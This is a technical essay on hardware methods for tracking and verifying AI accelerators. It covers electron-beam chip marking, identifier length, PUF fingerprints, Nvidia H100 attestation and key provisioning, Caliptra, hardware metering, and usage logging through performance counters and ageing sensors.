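Mapper went bankrupt on December 28, 2018. A month later ASML (2019) announced that it would buy Mapper's intellectual property and offer its technical staff jobs on ASML's own projects. Van Gerven, drawing on a reconstruction in the newspaper NRC Handelsblad, reports that the Pentagon had asked the Dutch government to keep the technology out of hostile hands, and that the government turned to ASML. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, saw little commercial value in unique chips. He called the market small and driven mainly by the US military: "We're talking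 one tool a year at most."

A very similar machine has since appeared in Texas. SecureFoundry (2025), a supplier to the US government, presented a system with 65,000 parallel beams, "originally pioneered in Europe", and advertises it for tracing individual dies. The company does not name Mapper, but the number of beams matches, and Dallas Innovates lists a SecureFoundry site in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. SecureFoundry says the machine suits process generations from 65 to 22 nanometres and patterned a 100-millimetre wafer in 15 minutes. A 300-millimetre wafer has nine times the area, so patterning one at the same rate would take more than two hours.

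### Multibeam's Secure Chip ID

Multibeam, a Californian company, builds its machine from an array of small columns, each with a single beam and its own controls. Its founder, David Lam, presented a marking method called Secure Chip ID at a lithography conference in February 2020. Lam (2020), in *Multicolumn e-beam lithography (MEBL) for IC traceability*, calls the method cost-efficient and tamperproof. Multibeam developed it under a US government contract, according to Semiconductor Digest. Almost everything public about the method's performance comes from the company.

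Like Mapper, Multibeam stores the number in vias. Lam recommended using the lowest via layer, which connects the first two levels of metal, and said that the method had no impact on die size or functionality and needed no custom processing. Hogan (2020), in *Going Maskless Brings Benefits*, reports the same talk but adds that the chip needs a small memory block and circuits to read it, which take up some area, and that the wafers have to leave the normal production flow for the electron-beam machine and return. The area would be negligible on a large accelerator die. The detour matters more, because foundries dislike any additional handling of valuable wafers that are already weeks into production.

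Lam's case against fuses, the usual way to store a number, is weaker. Lam said that fuse memory needs three or four additional masks and a programming circuit, and may be hard to shrink. But *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) describes a common type, made with antifuses, that needs no additional mask steps. An antifuse is a thin insulating layer that conducts once a voltage pulse has permanently broken it down. Hogan also reports Lam's claim that the favoured method, a fuse blown at package level, is open to tampering in a way that vias are not. That comparison omits fuses inside the die, which a manufacturer can burn at wafer test.

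The work on antifuses shows that they protect stored data less well than their makers had suggested. With a chip in hand and laboratory equipment for failure analysis, the researchers read out the stored bits. Vias have no obvious advantage here. Lam warned the same audience about attackers who take a chip apart layer by layer to see what is in it, and such attackers could see a pattern of vias. Vias are useful because they are hard to alter. Fuse memory stays writable until the manufacturer locks it, whereas a via cannot easily be added or removed once the upper wiring covers it.

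Lam also claimed that a system with six modules could process 60 wafers an hour. That is far above Mapper's figure, but writing a number takes much less drawing than patterning a whole wafer. A 64-bit number needs at most 64 vias, so a wafer with one large die in each of 91 fields needs fewer than 6,000, while a complete via layer on an advanced processor has billions per die. If Lam's claim is right and a wafer yields 60 accelerator dies, one system running continuously could mark 10 million dies in about four months. This supports Wennink's low estimate of demand. Marking every accelerator in the world would take only a few machines, which would help keep down the cost of a governance scheme but make it hard to build a business selling the machines.

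Neither company has announced a leading-edge accelerator with such a mark. Mapper's project ended at 40 nanometres. Multibeam said in 2020 that its method worked best at 45 nanometres and above. *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* (LaPedus) reports that the company's previous machine took only 200-millimetre wafers, while foundries make accelerators on 300-millimetre wafers. The American foundry SkyWater received a Multibeam system in 2024, and *Skywater to install high volume e-beam machine* (2024) lists secure chip ID among the services the system makes possible.

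Multibeam's new machine, the MBX, takes 300-millimetre wafers and draws features of 30 nanometres and below. The company still lists chip identification among its uses, but LaPedus writes that the MBX is not really intended for leading-edge logic. The lowest vias of a current accelerator are among its finest features, and EUV scanners resolve 13 nanometres, so Multibeam would probably have to put the number in a higher and coarser layer, which Lam says is possible. The order LaPedus reports for the MBX is from a Taiwanese university, with delivery planned for 2027. The US government's interest has also moved to advanced packaging research, which is what the $140 million in proposed funding that Multibeam (2026) announced in July is for. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* nevertheless names Multibeam among the companies that back the Chip Security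 Act and would probably benefit from it.

### How long the number has to be

An identifier for accelerators can be short. If a registry has to cover 10 million chips and one office assigns the numbers in order, 24 bits are enough, because they allow 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, values. But sequential numbering would require several factories to coordinate, and anyone who saw a few chips could estimate how many the manufacturer had made. Random numbers avoid both problems, but two chips could receive the same one.

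The size of that risk depends on the number of pairs of chips, which grows much faster than the number of chips. Among *n* chips there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 million chips form about 5 × 10¹³. Two random numbers of *b* bits coincide with probability 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup>. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of coinciding pairs:

| Length | Possible values | Expected coinciding pairs among 10 million chips |
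|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 11,600 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 0.000003 |

With 32-bit identifiers, the registry would contain thousands of duplicates, even though there are more than 400 possible values for every chip. With 64 bits, the probability of any duplicate is about 3 in a million. The additional 32 bits require 32 more via positions or fuses.

Longer numbers also make it harder to invent a valid one. With 24-bit numbers given out in order, a forger who picks a value at random has a 60% chance of matching a registered chip. With random 32-bit numbers the chance is about 1 in 430, and with 64 bits it is less than 1 in a trillion. But a forger who has seen a genuine chip can copy its number instead of guessing.

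### Copied numbers

In *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs*, Moyer imagines a company that loads a unique number into each of its processors to prevent counterfeiting. The processors report their numbers over the internet when they power on. To save money, the company has the numbers loaded in a factory without special security. Soon several chips report the same number, and the company cannot tell which is genuine.

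Writing the number in vias would not have prevented this. It stops an owner from changing the number in the genuine chip, but the owner can still read the number and put it into another chip, or into a program that sends it on request. The registry can reveal a copy only if both the original and the copy report. If the genuine accelerator is running in secret and a cheap substitute answers in its place, the registry contains no duplicate numbers.

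A permanent mark is still useful to an inspector who examines the hardware in person with trusted equipment. It would show, for example, that an accelerator seized from a smuggler was the one sold to a certain reseller two years earlier. But the smuggler in Malaysia whom CNAS described did not need to alter any numbers, because the chips were genuine and were moved after the inspectors left.

A remote check needs a device key instead (the next section explains how Nvidia uses one), and direct writing could supply it. A US patent, *Secure permanent integrated circuit personalization* (2021), covers using charged particle beams to write values, including encryption keys, into a chip's wiring in places that the chip's communication lines cannot read. But the writing machine has to get each key from a database, so anyone with a copy of that database can impersonate every chip in it.

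### Fingerprints that nobody has to write

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns random manufacturing variation into a number, which gives each chip its own value without a writing machine or a list of keys. The most common kind uses SRAM, the fast working memory already in processors. Each memory cell is a balanced circuit, so tiny differences between its transistors determine whether it settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The resulting pattern varies from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time a given chip starts.

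The pattern varies slightly because some cells are so evenly balanced that they settle differently on different days. This hardly matters for identification, since the registry can look for the closest match. Synopsys, which sells PUF designs, says that 0.2 kilobytes of SRAM are enough to tell chips apart, with nothing stored on the device. To use the pattern as a key, the chip has to correct the errors first, because a signature fails if a single bit is wrong.

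The masks carry the PUF circuit like any other part of the design, and the differences between chips arise on their own during production. Wafers don't have to leave the normal production line, and the method works on both old and the most advanced processes. This makes a PUF much easier to adopt at the wafer stage than an electron-beam mark. It is also more secure, because the secret originates inside the chip and never has to leave it. PUF sellers cite cost as another advantage. A presentation by PUFsecurity puts loading keys from outside at $0.50 to $2 per chip, plus an audited secure room. That is a lot for a cheap sensor, but for 10 million accelerators the per-chip cost totals $5–20 million, which is negligible when each sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

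A PUF still requires trust at the factory. Nobody can know its fingerprint in advance, so someone has to switch on each chip, usually at wafer test or final test, and enrol it. If that person enrols a fake chip, the registry will accept the fake from then on. A PUF that sends out its fingerprint is as easy to copy as a serial number. The safer design uses the fingerprint to derive a device key inside the chip and enrols only the matching public key, which a thief can't use to impersonate the chip.

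Researchers at MIT have found a way to do without the stored record, at least for paired chips. MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* reports the result, which they presented in February 2026. They place connected pairs of transistors along the border between two neighbouring chips on a wafer. Under LED light, a high voltage builds up until one transistor in the pair breaks down, and chance variation determines which. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer along the border, leaving half of the structure on each chip. Because the two chips share the outcome, each can later authenticate the other.

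In the prototype, the two fingerprints matched with more than 98% reliability. If this means that up to 2% of the bits differ, a 128-bit key would contain two or three errors on average, which ordinary error correction can handle. The researchers intend the method for small devices that always work as a pair, such as a sensor pill and the patch that receives its data. An accelerator and a guarantee processor are also such a pair, and it would help if each could detect that somebody had replaced the other. But the two chips would have to be neighbours on the same wafer, so a manufacturer would have to make a simple security chip in the same expensive process as the accelerator. The method also doesn't help an inspector who has neither chip.

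### ASML's monopoly

One argument for lithography as the best insertion point rests on ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain parts made with EUV lithography. If ASML agreed to a governance feature, the argument goes, every advanced accelerator would have it.

Advanced production cannot expand without ASML's machines, but it does not follow that they are the place to add identifiers or usage logging. The designer's masks determine whether a scanner prints a counting circuit, a PUF or neither, and ASML has no part in that choice.

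ASML could in theory develop a marking machine, since it bought Mapper's intellectual property. But the machine would be useless unless Nvidia and the other designers reserved a place on the chip for the number and added a circuit to read it. TSMC would also have to send its wafers through the machine, and somebody would have to run the registry. ASML's agreement would add little, because designers and a foundry willing to cooperate that much could use fuses or a PUF without a new machine.

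That leaves the crude option of withholding machines from foundries that make unmarked accelerators. ASML would need a way to inspect its customers' chips, and the threat would apply mainly to future deliveries and maintenance, since scanners already in the factories would keep printing. Governments could also regulate TSMC directly rather than through ASML. The threat would be most useful against an uncooperative foundry that still wanted EUV machines, and would have little force against SMIC, which already works without them.

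## A secret key in the processor: attestation on Nvidia's accelerators

Nvidia already sells a feature that does much of what a remote inspector would need. Each H100, Nvidia's 2022 data centre GPU, holds a device key and can sign statements about itself. The key is part of confidential computing, a feature Nvidia developed for customers who rent GPUs in someone else's data centre and do not want the owner to see their data. Before sending anything secret, these customers must verify that the GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware, without taking the owner's word for it.

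An export official or treaty inspector would want the same assurance but has less leverage. The cloud customer can refuse to send data to a GPU that fails the check, but an owner under inspection uses its own data and can leave the feature switched off.

### From the mask to the verifier's answer

Nvidia publishes overviews of the feature but no full specification. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by recording the traffic between Nvidia's drivers and an H100 and comparing it with the company's patents. Nertney (2023) gives Nvidia's own account in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*.

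The attestation procedure depends first on circuits defined by the masks. The H100 die contains several small control and security processors. Only one of them, SEC2, can access the device key, and another starts from code that no update can change. Gu and colleagues infer from the patents that SEC2 performs attestation, although Nvidia engineers said in a talk that a different processor on the same die does. They consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors lie inside the protected area. An auditor from a rival state might be more concerned about not knowing which circuit holds the key.

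The device key distinguishes one chip from another. It is a private key that produces signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check. According to Nertney, Nvidia burns a private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the public key, and destroys all copies of the private key "during the manufacturing process".

Nvidia enrols the chip by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. A verifier can look up the certificate using the chip's identifying number. This certificate is the fourth in a chain of five, in which each certificate is used to verify the next. The first is Nvidia's root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioner and the individual chip. The fifth covers a second key, the attestation key, which the chip derives itself.

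That happens at start-up, when the GPU loads its firmware in stages and checks Nvidia's signature on each stage before running it. The GPU also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The chip combines measurements of the firmware with its fused secret to derive the attestation key, and signs that key's certificate with the device key.

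To request a report, the verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns a report that contains this number and 64 records with measurements of its firmware and configuration, all signed with the attestation key. Each request contains a different number, so an owner cannot save a good report and send it again later.

The verifier then checks the chain of certificates against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, since the copy on the machine comes from a driver that somebody may have altered. It checks with Nvidia whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and it verifies the signature on the report. It also compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver, and fails the GPU if any of them don't match.

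Nvidia therefore supplies the chip, the firmware, the certificate and the reference values, and often decides whether the chip passes. Intel has its own verification service, but for GPUs it forwards the evidence to Nvidia's service and includes the reply in its answer. Nertney describes a local check for sites without a network connection, but this may miss recent revocations. A bank that rents GPUs has little reason to object to relying on Nvidia, because it trusts the company anyway, but a government that suspected Nvidia of working with Washington would have less reason to accept the result.

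A regulator or treaty body could reduce this dependence by certifying the chips itself. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a network card that can store customers' certificate chains alongside Nvidia's. Engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom have also contributed to a specification on device identity certificates from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware. If accelerators could also store other parties' certificates, an inspector could examine a chip once by hand and then certify its key. Nvidia could then no longer add fictitious chips to the registry, but the inspector would still have to trust that nobody had copied the key at the factory.

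### From single GPUs to whole racks

Nvidia added these protections over several generations. The V100 authenticated its firmware, and the next two generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Nvidia says the root of trust on the die and the measured start-up arrived with Hopper, the H100's generation.

Hopper's protected mode for eight GPUs left data unencrypted as it travelled between them, a gap that matters for AI training. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those links. In the check that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the verifier receives one signed statement from the Intel processor about the customer's software and another from the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the chain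 of signatures proves valid.

The current generation extends this to a whole rack. Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced at the CES trade fair in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, VentureBeat reports. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says it runs nearly as fast as it would without encryption. A talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system.

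Rack-level attestation is useful for governance because an inspector needs to know which accelerators work together on a training run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypted links for this purpose and note that the links could also limit how many accelerators an owner can connect.

However, the whole feature is optional. Nertney lists an "off" mode, which is simply the H100's standard operation, and the software that runs the host machine chooses the mode. An owner who never attests loses no computing power. (Confidential mode also disables the performance counters that a usage log would need, a problem for the next section.)

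Owners would have a reason to attest if the accelerator stopped working without it. Petrie and Aarne outline firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, who would give it only after auditors had received evidence that the owner was following the rules. The H100 already rejects firmware without Nvidia's signature, so an owner could not easily install a version without this requirement. But this would give the manufacturer or regulator the power to switch off other people's accelerators, which makes it a much bigger political step than attestation.

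### At which stage the key enters the chip

Nvidia's public descriptions do not make clear when the company sets the device key. Nertney mentions only the manufacturing process, and Gu and colleagues write "during silicon manufacturing". Either phrase could mean wafer test, when the dies are still on the wafer, or final test, after packaging.

*Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) reports the view of Matthew Areno, an engineer at Intel, that the industry has no standard description of the phases of chip supply. His own model has seven phases and places provisioning, the loading of keys and settings, between testing and deployment. For the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack, Nvidia runs a separate certificate authority for each manufacturing facility, under one at its headquarters, according to its *TPM Certificates*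 (2026). Nvidia may have a similar arrangement for the H100, whose certificate chain includes a provisioner certificate, but this is an inference.

The stage at which a chip gets its key determines who could copy the key. At wafer test, the people with access work for the foundry or a test house. If Nvidia waited until board assembly, the packaging plant and the board maker would also have handled the chip before it had an identity. *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research company Flashbots, says that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip between fabrication and delivery.

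Nertney's sentence about destroying all copies also implies that copies exist outside the chip for a time. In the usual version of this practice, which Flashbots calls key injection, somebody generates the key externally and then stores it in the chip. Flashbots rejects this method because whoever generates the key can keep a copy, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Anyone with the private keys of 2,400 H100s could sign reports for all of them on a computer without a GPU.

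That danger is remote for Nvidia's commercial customers, since the company would ruin a valuable business by cheating them, but it is serious for a treaty between rival states. Each side would have to believe that no factory employee or intelligence service had ever diverted the keys, and that no court had ever ordered them handed over.

### Keys that no factory sees

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data centre chips. A chip designer adds the published circuit to its own die, so the masks include it like any other part of the processor. Outsiders can read Caliptra's design, but not those of Nvidia's own security processors.

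CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a factory gives such a chip its identity. The chip passes through a series of states, recorded in fuses, and can never return to an earlier one. After initial testing, a tester moves the chip to the manufacturing state and has a 64-byte secret seed burned into the chip's fuses. Caliptra derives a key pair from the seed and sends a certificate request. A separate machine, which the guide recommends keeping on an isolated factory network, checks the request and signs the certificate. The tester then moves the chip to the production state, which closes ordinary debugging access.

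The guide describes these steps as if they all took place at final test, but lets each company choose the stage. The tester programs the random seed through Caliptra's own core, but the guide does not specify whether the core generates it. If it does, the seed need never exist outside the chip, but if the tester supplies it, Caliptra has the same weakness as key injection.

Caliptra offers some protection in either case. The chip has four spare slots of 8 bytes each, which its owner can fill with random values after delivery. Caliptra uses these values to derive a second identity, so a copy of the factory seed is not enough to impersonate the chip. This works well for a cloud company that distrusts its suppliers, but a governance scheme must guard against the owner, so an inspector would have to fill the slots and enrol the second identity.

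Another advantage of Caliptra is that it provides for two certificates, one that uses elliptic-curve cryptography, like the H100's device key, and one meant to resist quantum computers. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the H100's key, and Nvidia cannot replace a key in the fuses of a chip it has already sold. The main drawback of the second certificate is storage, because its signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve one.

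Flashbots describes what a chip needs to generate its own key without help from a factory. A circuit on the die turns electrical noise into random numbers, and only that circuit is wired to write to the memory that holds the key. The essay recommends combining this with a physically unclonable function, the kind of fingerprint circuit described in the previous section, so that a thief would have to defeat both.

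It also recommends delaying the key until the buyer receives the chip, so that earlier handlers have no key to steal. This is sensible for keeping secrets from the supply chain, but it conflicts with tracking chips, because an accelerator without a key has no strong identity during the part of its journey when a smuggler might divert it. A governance scheme would do better to have the chip generate its key inside the factory and to enrol the public half at once.

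In *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware*, Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019) built a working example on a commercial reprogrammable chip. During set-up, the chip generates a key pair, signs the one configuration that it will accept, and stores the private key where only that configuration can reach it. From then on, even the manufacturer cannot change the chip directly. The design removes the need to trust the manufacturer after set-up, but Coughlin and colleagues still assume that the manufacturer is honest when it makes and provisions the device, because it could otherwise build in a back door or a random number generator with predictable output.

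### Chips missing from the records

Even perfect keys identify only chips that somebody has enrolled. An accelerator that leaves production without being enrolled has no certificate and would fail every check, but no inspector would know to ask for it. If an enrolled accelerator disappears, the registry still has its number, and an inspector can demand to see it.

A small amount of false reporting could keep many processors out of the registry. At 60 good dies per wafer, 10 million accelerators take about 167,000 wafers. If a test house falsely reported one good die per wafer as faulty and kept it, about 167,000 processors would be missing from the registry, roughly 70 times as many chips as in the Malaysian smuggling case.

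The thief would then need to package the dies, because a bare die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory and an interposer. Few companies can assemble the three. If each accelerator takes eight stacks of memory, 167,000 accelerators need more than 1.3 million stacks, and the memory makers would notice selling that many. An auditor who compared the records of the foundry, the memory makers and the packagers would have a good chance of finding a theft on that scale. False reporting at final test is harder to detect this way, because the chips are already complete and their parts are accounted for.

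Chip designers have worried about this for decades, though for commercial reasons. A foundry has the masks for a customer's chip and could make more chips than the customer ordered, and a test house could sell chips it had reported as rejects. The methods for preventing this are called hardware metering.

Koushanfar and Qu proposed an early scheme in *Hardware Metering* (2001), in which the designer leaves a small part of the circuit programmable so that chips made from the same masks can do the same job with slightly different internal arrangements. If two chips on the market have the same arrangement, or a chip is not on the designer's list, that is evidence of unauthorised production.

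Suppose a foundry with an order for 1 million chips makes another 100,000 and gives each the arrangement of a legitimate chip. An investigator who examines 5,000 chips at random can compare about 12.5 million pairs, of which roughly one in 6 million matches. The investigator should therefore expect about two matches, and has an 87% chance of finding at least one. This makes the method good at exposing large-scale overproduction if the extra chips reach a market where the investigator can buy them. It does not stop the extra chips from working, and it would not catch a state that kept them in its own data centres.

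Later schemes were designed to make unauthorised chips useless. In *EPIC* (2008), Roy, Koushanfar and Markov added logic gates that garble the circuit's results unless the chip holds the right unlocking key. Each chip generates its own key pair when first switched on, and the foundry sends the public key to the designer. The designer returns the unlocking key, encrypted so that only that chip can read it. This is attractive for governance because a chip can't work until it is enrolled. The foundry has to request an unlocking key for each working chip, and the designer can count the requests.

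In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed that an attacker with a locked circuit's design and one working chip could recover the unlocking key for most of the circuits they tested. A foundry is well placed to get both. Researchers have since proposed stronger locks, many of which others have broken.

Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor addressed the problem of a dishonest test house with their Secure Split-Test (2013). A factory normally has to know whether a chip passed its tests, which allows it to lie. In their scheme, the chip scrambles its test results so that only the designer can tell whether it passed, and the designer unlocks only the chips that did. The drawback is that the designer has to take part in testing every chip, which involves a good deal of communication with the factory. A revised version the following year was meant to reduce that communication.

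None of the Nvidia papers discussed here describes a lock of this kind, possibly because TSMC would already risk losing its largest customers by overproducing, and a fault in the lock could ruin a valuable chip. Flashbots points out that locking assures the designer that the foundry is following the rules, but gives the chip's user no such assurance. A regulator who relied on locking would depend on Nvidia to report every chip it unlocked.

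### A feature on the same mask as the processor

Petrie and Aarne argue that a circuit on the processor's own mask cannot be missing from stolen parts. The same argument covers dies that the foundry never reports. Leaving the circuit out would require redesigning the chip and paying for new masks, a far larger conspiracy than stealing a few boxes.

The argument holds for the circuit but not for the key, because a die stolen before its fuses are programmed contains the whole attestation circuit but no identity. An accelerator like the H100, for which attestation is optional, might still compute without a certificate. If the chip could not compute until someone had enrolled it, as EPIC intended, the stolen die would be nearly worthless. A governance scheme would therefore need such a lock as well as the shared mask, but these locks have a poor record.

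The shared mask also offers no protection against a foundry or designer that alters the circuit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. It lists scanning a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design as an unsolved problem.

Open designs such as Caliptra solve only part of this. An auditor can read the code, but the finished layout depends on the foundry's confidential description of its manufacturing process. According to an essay by Flashbots, the most advanced process with an openly published description is a 130-nanometre one, many generations behind current accelerators. Flashbots also says that smaller features make a chip harder to tamper with but harder to inspect, because imaging has limited precision. A state that did not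 trust TSMC or Nvidia would find it easier to audit a simple security chip made separately on an older process, but that chip could be stolen before it is fitted.

### What Nvidia promises against physical attack

Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", meaning that devices placed on the connections between components, such as the one between the GPU and the rest of the computer, should not be able to read data or code. They explicitly exclude sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the package to probe the wiring inside or the memory next to the processor, which they consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

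The exclusion is reasonable for cloud computing, because an employee who wanted to spy on a customer would have to remove an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars, take it to a laboratory and probably ruin it. But a government that owned thousands of accelerators could afford to ruin a few hundred while learning how to attack them. O'Gara and colleagues think that governance mechanisms may have to resist attackers with the resources of a state.

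Because each chip has its own key, a government that extracted one key could impersonate only one accelerator. To hide 2,400, it would have to repeat the work 2,400 times. A stolen batch of factory key records would be much more useful to it, which is another reason to have chips generate their own keys.

The weaknesses published so far mostly concern the systems around the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that an attacker in control of the host computer could read, and partly alter, some unencrypted information about messages to the GPU, and reported this to Nvidia. They also cite a series of flaws in the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors that needed firmware updates. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used physical access to a server's memory to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, and signing keys from software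 running in AMD's protected mode. The attack also undermined Nvidia's feature, because that feature relies on the host processor's protection.

The last case is worse for a customer who wants to keep data secret than for an inspector who only wants to identify the GPU, because the researchers did not extract the key inside the GPU. If such a key leaked, Nvidia could revoke the chip's certificate, and every later check would fail. But someone would have to discover the theft first, and a government that had extracted keys to hide its accelerators would take care to use them only when an inspector asked for a check.

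## Counting use on the chip: performance counters and embedded security blocks

To find out how much work an accelerator has done, which attestation cannot show, an inspector needs a usage log.

The log would mainly record the number of arithmetic operations, because laws such as the EU's AI Act set their limits in that unit. Running time is a useful check because it limits how many operations a chip can have performed. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 2,400 of them would need about 49 days at full speed to reach the Act's limit of 10²⁵. If their logs show 30 days of use, the owner cannot have trained a model of that size on them in 16-bit arithmetic. But 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast and would take only 24 days, so the log should also record the number format.

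Counts of operations and hours do not show what the computing was for. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to spend 80% of its computing on inference, meaning the use of finished models, when the whole data centre is working on one training run. Network traffic can help expose this, because accelerators that train a model together constantly exchange results. Memory traffic can also help. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals of this kind, although nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work.

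### Why the count has to come from the chip

Developers already count their operations in software, using formulas based on the model's design. These counts can be badly wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 288 of Nvidia's own GPUs that seemed to run at 54% of the hardware's maximum speed, while counters on the chips showed 26%. The software's formula used the full data width of 2,048 numbers for a part of the model that actually compressed the data to 512, and so overstated the operations about threefold.

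Measuring from outside avoids relying on the developer's formulas but is less precise. *FLOP Around and Find Out* tested this approach on two older Nvidia V100 GPUs. The best estimates, which used power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, had a median error of 10.4%. The error rose to about 25% for workloads designed to mislead the estimator, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. Power readings alone gave a median error of 12.9%, which is encouraging for inspectors because a power meter is easy to install and reveals little about the model.

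A device that taps the accelerator's outside connections would miss most of its activity, including the arithmetic, which happens on the die. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, but only 128 gigabytes a second, or 4% as much, over the connection that leads to the wider network.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores what an inspector can learn without trusting the GPU or its host computer. The inspector sends the GPU computing problems and times the answers, which arrive later if the chip is busy with something else. This could support an owner's claim that an accelerator is currently idle, but it doesn't show past use, and solving the problems takes power and computing time. Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as indications of use, not proof.

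### Counters built for debugging

Accelerators already contain performance counters, small circuits that tally events so that programmers can see why their code is slow. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, a presentation from RWTH Aachen University (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026), lists the measurements that Nvidia's GPUs have made available since the H100 generation. These include overall utilisation, the mix of instructions, memory use, and traffic to the host computer and to other GPUs.

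Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia estimate how much arithmetic a GPU does from two readings. One is the share of clock cycles in which its matrix units, which do nearly all the arithmetic in AI, are active. The other is the current clock speed as a share of its maximum. Multiplying the two gives the fraction of peak performance in use. If the matrix units of an H100 are active in 45% of cycles and the clock runs at 89% of its maximum, the chip is working at 40% of its peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

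In controlled tests on the H100, this estimate was off by 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points on average, depending on the number format. Most of the error came from padding, in which the chip fills incomplete blocks of numbers with zeros and multiplies those too.

The comparison was less tidy on real work, with a correlation of only 0.53 between the counters and the developers' own figures across 608 training jobs. It rose to 0.78 after Pedersen and colleagues removed 82 jobs affected by two mistakes in the developers' formulas. The higher correlation is a fairer test of the counters, though the mistakes show how unreliable self-reported figures can be. In a later training project on 6,144 GPUs, the correlation between the job averages was 0.98.

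The counters are therefore accurate enough for a legal threshold, at least when nobody interferes with them. But they measure utilisation, and converting that to operations requires knowing the number format. Wassermann and colleagues' list separates integer, half-precision and double-precision matrix work but has no separate entry for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and a mistake about that format would double or halve the total.

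The larger problem is that the counters are not secure. Monfared and colleagues write that the H100 has no sealed log, and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, falsify or suppress its counters. The counters are debugging tools, which do not need protection against their own users. Nvidia's confidential mode is even less useful to an inspector because it switches the counters off. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an outsider could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. A development mode keeps the encryption and leaves the counters on, but it is meant for improving programs, not for protecting customers' secrets.

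A usage log could avoid this conflict by reporting only a daily total, which would reveal much less about a program than readings every few seconds. Firmware inside the GPU might read the counters, keep a running total, and sign it once a day with the attestation key. The firmware must be signed by Nvidia, which would prevent the owner from installing an altered version but also means that only Nvidia could add the logging.

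### Adding up a training run

Measuring the size of a training run requires combining the totals from all the accelerators that took part. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator attach its log to the data it sends. The receiver would keep a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced that data.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each kept only a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although together they performed only 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

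An owner could still hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor approve incoming data, or that the hardware accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, an owner who chained ten runs to reach 10²⁷ would need at least 30 months. Performance counters cannot impose such a delay, which would require a circuit that all data entering the accelerator must pass through.

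### Sensors that measure a chip's age

Another way to estimate use is to measure wear. Voltage and heat gradually trap electric charge in a transistor's insulating layer, which makes the transistor switch more slowly. In the early 2010s Xuehui Zhang, Mohammad Tehranipoor and others designed sensors based on this effect to detect recycled chips, which dishonest dealers remove from scrapped equipment and sell as new.

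The sensor compares two identical ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates around which a signal circulates. One runs whenever the chip has power, and the other runs only during measurements. Both start at nearly the same speed, so any later difference in speed indicates how long the chip has been in use. Software cannot reset the sensor, which needs neither a battery nor memory.

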